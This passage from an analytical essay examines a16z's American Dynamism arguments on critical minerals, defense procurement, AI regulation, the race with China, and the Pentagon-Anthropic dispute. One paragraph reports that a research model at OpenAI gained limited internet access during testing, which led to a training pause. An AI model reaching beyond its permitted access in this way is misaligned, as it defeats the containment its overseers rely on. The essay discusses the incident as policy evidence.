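The state also plays a bigger role in his partners' examples than the slogan suggests. Ben Horowitz, a16z's other cofounder, said the American chip industry came out of the race to the moon, when the government promised to buy chips that met its specifications. Ulevitch cited Operation Warp Speed, in which Washington promised to distribute any COVID vaccine that a company could create. Private companies did the inventing in both cases, but the government removed much of their risk by guaranteeing demand.

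### What private capital can't do alone

Minerals are the hardest case for Boyle's remedy, as Price-Wright said in their joint interview with MCJ. Mines often go bankrupt, she said, and China could flood the market to crash prices and put an American producer out of business. She thinks a company would have to control the whole chain from mine to customer, probably with the federal government helping to set contracts and prices. She called this "a very hard problem for venture capital to solve alone".

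Refineries outside the dominant country cost about 50 percent more to run on average, according to the IEA, and between 20 percent and more than 150 percent more to build. Suppose a Chinese refinery can produce a kilogram of some metal for $50 and an American one for $75. At a market price of $80, both make money. If the Chinese company cuts its price to $45, it loses $5 a kilogram, but an American company that matches it loses $30. Investors can't know how long a price war would last, so they may never build the American plant.

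A price floor deals with this directly. If the government guarantees $80, it pays the American company the difference of $35 a kilogram, or $35 million a year for a plant that makes 1,000 metric tons. A private company still builds and runs the refinery, but taxpayers carry the risk that China will cut its prices. Matisek notes that the Pentagon has already agreed to price floors in a deal with MP Materials, an American rare-earth company.

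The sums are also too large for venture funds. The IEA estimates that countries outside China need to invest about $60 billion over ten years to meet their own demand for magnet rare earths. Boyle's newest fund, which has to cover every sector she invests in, would pay for about 2 percent of that. Price-Wright partly agrees, saying that venture money might build a company's first factory but that relying on it for the company's whole life would be "totally not sustainable".

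Battery makers in the United States already depend on industrial policy. The Korean company LG Energy Solution reported operating earnings of more than $400 million in 2024, but it would have lost about $650 million without American tax credits. The military can't replace that support alone, because battery plants need large, steady orders and most of those come from carmakers. New plants can also take more than five years to approach full output.

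Private capital is more useful when the problem is technical. A startup that found a cheaper way to separate rare earths would shrink the cost gap, whereas a price floor only compensates producers for it. The IEA reports that venture investment in critical minerals has recovered, with more of it going to AI for exploration and extraction.

The Pentagon could also help by paying more for parts made outside China. Tripling the price of rare earths would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1 percent, and the effect on the cost of an expensive missile is probably small too. So Boyle's remedy can work for many components if the government will pay for secure supplies as well as speed.

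Stockpiles could help for a while. The IEA estimates that storing a year's imports of magnet rare earths for all countries outside China would have a net cost of about $200 million a year. The United States announced a minerals stockpile, Project Vault, in early 2026, according to USGS (2026). But Matisek estimates that new rare-earth and magnet plants take three to seven years to reach full output, so a one-year reserve would run out before they were ready.

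### Boyle's financial interest

Boyle's firm profits if officials take her advice. In 2022 she told Noahpinion that she and other investors were educating officials, not lobbying, which she defined as pushing for a change in policy. By September 2025 she was publicly backing procurement legislation. She also told MCJ that the firm introduces its startups to Pentagon officials and regulators as early as possible and helps the startups reach the right congressional committees. At least some of this is now lobbying by her own definition. It isn't improper, but it is close to what Auchincloss worried about.

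Some of a16z's claims are better supported than others. Price-Wright's 99 percent figures were too high, and the error makes the firm's investments look more urgent. But the rare-earth restrictions were real, and the IEA, which has no stake in a16z's companies, also considers the dependence dangerous. Price-Wright's admission about venture capital is believable partly because it limits what her firm can promise. But the admission isn't entirely against the firm's interest, because government price guarantees would make its mining investments safer.

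Officials who hear a pitch from one of these startups should compare it with options that would earn a16z nothing, such as a larger stockpile of magnets or a long contract with a Korean battery maker. Ulevitch himself said batteries could come from American allies. If an ally can supply a part sooner and more cheaply, the military doesn't need a new American company to make it.

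## What the race with China implies for AI policy

Boyle's case for factories and faster procurement doesn't settle how the government should regulate AI. A country could buy hundreds of thousands of drones and still require safety tests for every frontier model. Her firm argues for light regulation of AI, often by pointing to China, but she has said much less than that herself.

### What Boyle has said about AI rules

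Boyle told Noahpinion in 2022 that she tries not to focus on policy changes "because I don't work in policy". In the same interview she said that housing, education and health care, the sectors with the most regulation and subsidy, are the only ones where innovation hasn't brought costs down. She didn't extend the point to AI.

She has since backed procurement legislation, and she still talks about procurement when policy comes up. In the February 2026 interview that a16z published, the journalist Andy Serwer asked her what government could do better. She answered that new companies should be able to compete fairly for military contracts, and did not mention AI rules. She does accept some government limits on technology when she sees a security danger, and approved of restrictions on Chinese drones. Police departments had been flying drones made by the Chinese company DJI, which she called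 a national security threat, partly because of where the data might go.

Boyle came closest to discussing AI policy in March 2026, in her session with Karp, titled "AI in Defense of the West" (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). She told Karp that Washington understands AI is zero-sum, meaning that one country's gain is another's loss, but that Silicon Valley prefers to think everyone can win. She asked what he would say to the builders of large language models, who think their technology is new and "needs to be treated differently". Her wording suggests some impatience with AI companies that want special treatment, but she didn't propose any rule.

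Boyle's conversation with the State Department's Sarah Rogers covered the risks of censorship and overregulation. The summary of the conversation doesn't attribute that worry to either of them. Rogers is the one who wants "AI with a Western soul."

Boyle wants the United States to win an AI race with China, but in these conversations she didn't say whether the government should license frontier models, whether states should pass their own AI laws, or whether companies should release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

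### What her firm wants

Other people at a16z speak for the firm on AI policy. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, and American technology supremacy "a first class political issue". Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, and Colin McCune, its head of government affairs, apply these views to AI in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. Perault also discussed the firm's agenda with Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal and policy officer, in CSIS's *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026).

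The firm's main principle is that the government should regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development. If a criminal cloned someone's voice to steal money, prosecutors would charge the criminal with fraud, but the company that trained the model would not have needed a license. The firm argues that regulating development would burden startups more than trillion-dollar companies. A hypothetical $2 million compliance bill would take a fifth of a startup's $10 million but would be a negligible expense for Google.

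A16z also wants open-weight models to stay legal. Two of its general partners, Martin Casado and Anjney Midha, made that case in a podcast episode listed on Podfriend. They said critics had wrongly equated open models with nuclear risks, and that China's rapid progress had helped move Washington from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". In The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), Andreessen pointed out that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek make competitive models at a fraction of American costs. If the best free models are Chinese, developers around the world will probably build on them.

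Chinese competition in open-weight models is a problem for the United States. In December 2026, Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI (2026) reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Ergo on two coding tests.

The firm spends money to promote its positions. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a survey for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Johnston (2026) reports that a16z helped launch a $100 million super PAC and successfully pushed for an executive order meant to undermine state AI laws. Johnston is a harsh critic of the firm, but a16z doesn't hide its wish to shape these laws. Boyle is a partner and may well agree with all of this, but under the disclaimer on a16z's site, views in its podcasts belong to the people who express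 them.

### The argument in four premises

Business leaders argue that the United States has to lift its AI regulations quickly or lose to China, as Chris Chivvis put it when he introduced a Carnegie Endowment discussion of the subject. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will have the most military and economic power.
2. The contest is close enough for a short delay to change who wins.
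3. Rules on developing AI slow American companies more than Chinese ones.
4. The delay does more damage than the rules prevent.

Neither Boyle nor her firm lays the argument out this way, and she has asserted only part of it.

| Premise | Boyle | Others at a16z |
|---|---|---|
| AI leadership decides power | Asserts a version: AI is zero-sum and America has to win | Assert it |
| The contest is close | Calls it a race, but doesn't say how close | Andreessen sees a two-horse race |
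| Rules slow America more than China | Doesn't assert it | Say such rules hurt American startups; the comparison with China is a reconstruction |
| Delay costs more than it prevents | Doesn't assert it | Suggest it when they play down the risks; the full claim is a reconstruction |

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each is 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the argument has about a 41 percent chance of being sound.

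### Whether AI leadership decides national power

According to an unsigned line on a16z's American Dynamism page, China is "already building autonomous weapons at scale," and the question is whether America will build them first or let Beijing set the rules of war. This is a little confused, since America can't be first if China is already building them, but the worry behind it is reasonable.

Boyle's own emphasis on production is the best objection to this premise. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, from June 2026, says the United States leads in large models and commercial software, while China leads in physical AI, meaning AI in machines such as robots. On Boyle's view of war, China's lead might be more useful.

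Karp would reply that AI already wins battles. He told Boyle that Project Maven, which Palantir took up after Google, lets America find targets in a way no other country can. Gioino reports that the Pentagon confirmed Anthropic's Claude Opus was key to preparing the American and Israeli strike on Iran. This is good evidence that AI helps an army that uses it well, but weaker evidence about a war with China, which has its own capable models. It also doesn't show how much a lead of a few months is worth. Karp sells the software he was praising, and he said that an army needs software, hardware and AI together.

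"Zero-sum" describes the military balance better than the economy. If AI helps a Chinese hospital diagnose cancer earlier, no American is worse off. American companies can lose sales to Chinese ones, but that is ordinary trade competition and doesn't by itself justify dropping a safety rule.

### How close the contest is

Kyle Chan of Brookings doubts that "race" is the right word. In The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, he says the two countries have very different goals for AI. Similarly, Matt Sheehan says on Your Undivided Attention that if China had a limited number of leading chips and wanted a Manhattan Project for AI, it would probably not tell local officials across the country to use AI in health care and manufacturing.

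Chips are China's main limit, while energy is one of its advantages. The journalist Jordan Schneider discusses the rivalry in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. If that title is right, American export controls on chips do more to protect the American lead than looser rules for American labs would. Export controls are themselves a heavy form of regulation. A16z's partners could reply that Chinese companies have done a lot with fewer chips, and that a government can change its goals quickly. Both points are fair and make it risky to count on a long lead.

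Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

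Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, calls distillation a threat to the economics of AI in The a16z Show's *AI, Supply Chains, and the Future of Economic Power* (2026). Distillation lets a rival cheaply copy much of the ability of a model that an American company paid the full cost of developing. If the official whom Reuters quotes is right, faster American development won't produce a lasting lead, because each new model gives Chinese companies something better to copy. Closer checks on who uses American models would help more than faster development.

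### Whom the rules would slow

Andreessen blames regulation for slow productivity growth. By his figures, American productivity grew three times as fast between 1880 and 1930 as it has since 1971, and twice as fast between 1930 and 1970. But these figures cover the whole economy, and much besides regulation changed after 1971. We can't use them to estimate how long a safety test would delay a frontier model, or to predict what Chinese companies would do in the meantime.

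China also regulates AI, so a16z can't accurately say that Chinese companies face no rules. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer certain services to the public. The measures exempt research not released to the public, so they interfere less with development than a license to train a model would. A16z could cite this difference to support its own approach.

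In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says the common belief that China wouldn't slow down if America did is "complete BS". Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, complains that people in the AI industry often admit they aren't China experts and then defend American strategy with confident claims about China. Thompson is right that claims about China need evidence, including Graylin's. Even if Chinese officials would welcome limits, the United States would need a way to check that Chinese labs were keeping to them.

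Distillation also weakens the claim that rules hurt America more. A Chinese company can't copy a model it can't use, so a safety review that delays an American release by a month also delays the copying by about a month. How much this matters depends on how much Chinese progress relies on copying, which the American official and the people close to Chinese developers disagree about. Those who stress the threat from distillation should therefore worry less about short delays before release.

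A law could also spare most startups by applying only to the few models that cost the most to train. That would address much of a16z's concern about small companies, but not all of it, because many startups build on large open-weight models, and a strict rule could stop developers from releasing those models.

### Whether delay costs more than it prevents

The last premise is a comparison of expected losses. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of an AI disaster by *p* and the disaster would do harm *H*. Suppose the rule also raises the chance of losing the race by *q*, and losing would do harm *L*. The rule is worth having if

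*p* × *H* > *q* × *L*

If disaster and defeat were equally bad, a rule that made disaster one percentage point less likely and defeat half a point more likely would be worth adopting. Nobody knows these numbers. People who argue for light regulation because of the race usually say a lot about *L* and assume that *q* is large.

One case from 2026 suggests that *q* can be small. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The 11-day pause was about 6 percent of a six-month lead, if America has one. A licensing process could take far longer, so this case supports short, targeted pauses more than it supports rules in general.

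The incident is also awkward for a16z's main principle. The model got onto the internet during research, before any customer had used it, so a law that covers only harmful uses might not apply, and if it did, it would act only after the damage. In *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), the former Microsoft executive argues that existing laws may already deal with many of the risks people attribute to AI, and that governments are regulating the technology before they understand it. His case is good for fraud, where the law applies largely regardless of the tool the criminal used, but weaker for accidents inside laboratories.

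Casado and Midha prefer to ask about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. This is a sensible test for open-weight models, because banning an American model prevents little harm if a Chinese one with the same abilities is already free to download. The test is less reassuring for a model that can do something new, because its developer can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them.

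Racing can make all of this worse. A lab that fears a rival will release first has a reason to cut its testing short. The rival has the same reason, so both may test less than they would like. When Boyle said Silicon Valley doesn't think in zero-sum terms, Karp answered that the AI companies do, but against each other. A testing rule that bound all the American companies would relieve the pressure from that competition, but it would not bind DeepSeek, so some pressure would remain.

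### National security as a reason for state control

People who say AI will decide national power usually want the government to interfere less. But if AI is that important, officials also have a strong reason to control who builds it, who can buy it and on what terms.

Karp warned Boyle's audience that if AI companies take away white-collar jobs and also refuse to help the military, left and right will agree to nationalize the industry. He wanted the companies to prevent this by settling on their own rules first, as Hollywood did when it created film ratings to keep Washington from imposing them. Boyle did not respond to the warning and moved on to her question about zero-sum thinking. In 2022 she had told Noahpinion that automation in manufacturing and other physical industries would create more jobs, which would weaken part of Karp's argument, but she didn't mention this.

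Karp had in mind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all had Pentagon contracts that limited how the military could use their models, and the Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "all lawful purposes". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Karp told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon had no plans to use these products at home and that its terms concerned only foreigners in war. He had a stake in the dispute because Palantir's platform relies on frontier models, including Claude. Gioino notes that losing access would force an expensive change in the middle of Palantir's contracts.

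The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had already ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said at an event in May that the Anthropic question touched many areas of policy (Milken Institute, 2026). He treated the choice of models for classified military work as a separate issue from Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

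The Commerce Department went further on June 12, when it used export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. A June executive order had set up a voluntary framework for showing top models to the government up to 30 days before release, and stated that no license was required. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

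A16z has long opposed licenses for AI models. Yet the federal government came close to creating them through national security powers, without a new act of Congress. A licensing law would at least have to specify which models it covers and how a company could appeal. Startups may find an unwritten system harder to deal with than a written one, because they can't afford to keep people in Washington to find out what officials want.

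Boyle's conversations with Karp and Rogers both took place before the June order, so they don't show her view of it. The dispute with Anthropic was already public, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took questions about it at the same summit, Axios (2026) reported. Boyle alluded to it without naming Anthropic, telling Karp that America's adversaries were watching "contracting wars that are playing out in press releases". She didn't say which side was right. When Karp later said that executives who are brilliant at technology may be bad at negotiating contracts, she called it one of the most important lessons for founders in the room, which hints at some sympathy for the Pentagon.

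Her remarks a few weeks earlier point the other way. In the February interview, published by a16z, she said the Pentagon has to work with the best companies, and noted that SpaceX and Palantir both had to sue the government before they could compete for its contracts. Anthropic also went to court, but over the terms of use rather than the right to bid. If the military should buy whatever works best, it is hard to see why it should blacklist the maker of a model it had just relied on in Iran. A defender of the Pentagon would answer that a supplier who can restrict a weapon's use isn't reliable, however good the product is. Boyle's stated principles don't settle whether the quality of the product or the reliability of the supplier matters more.
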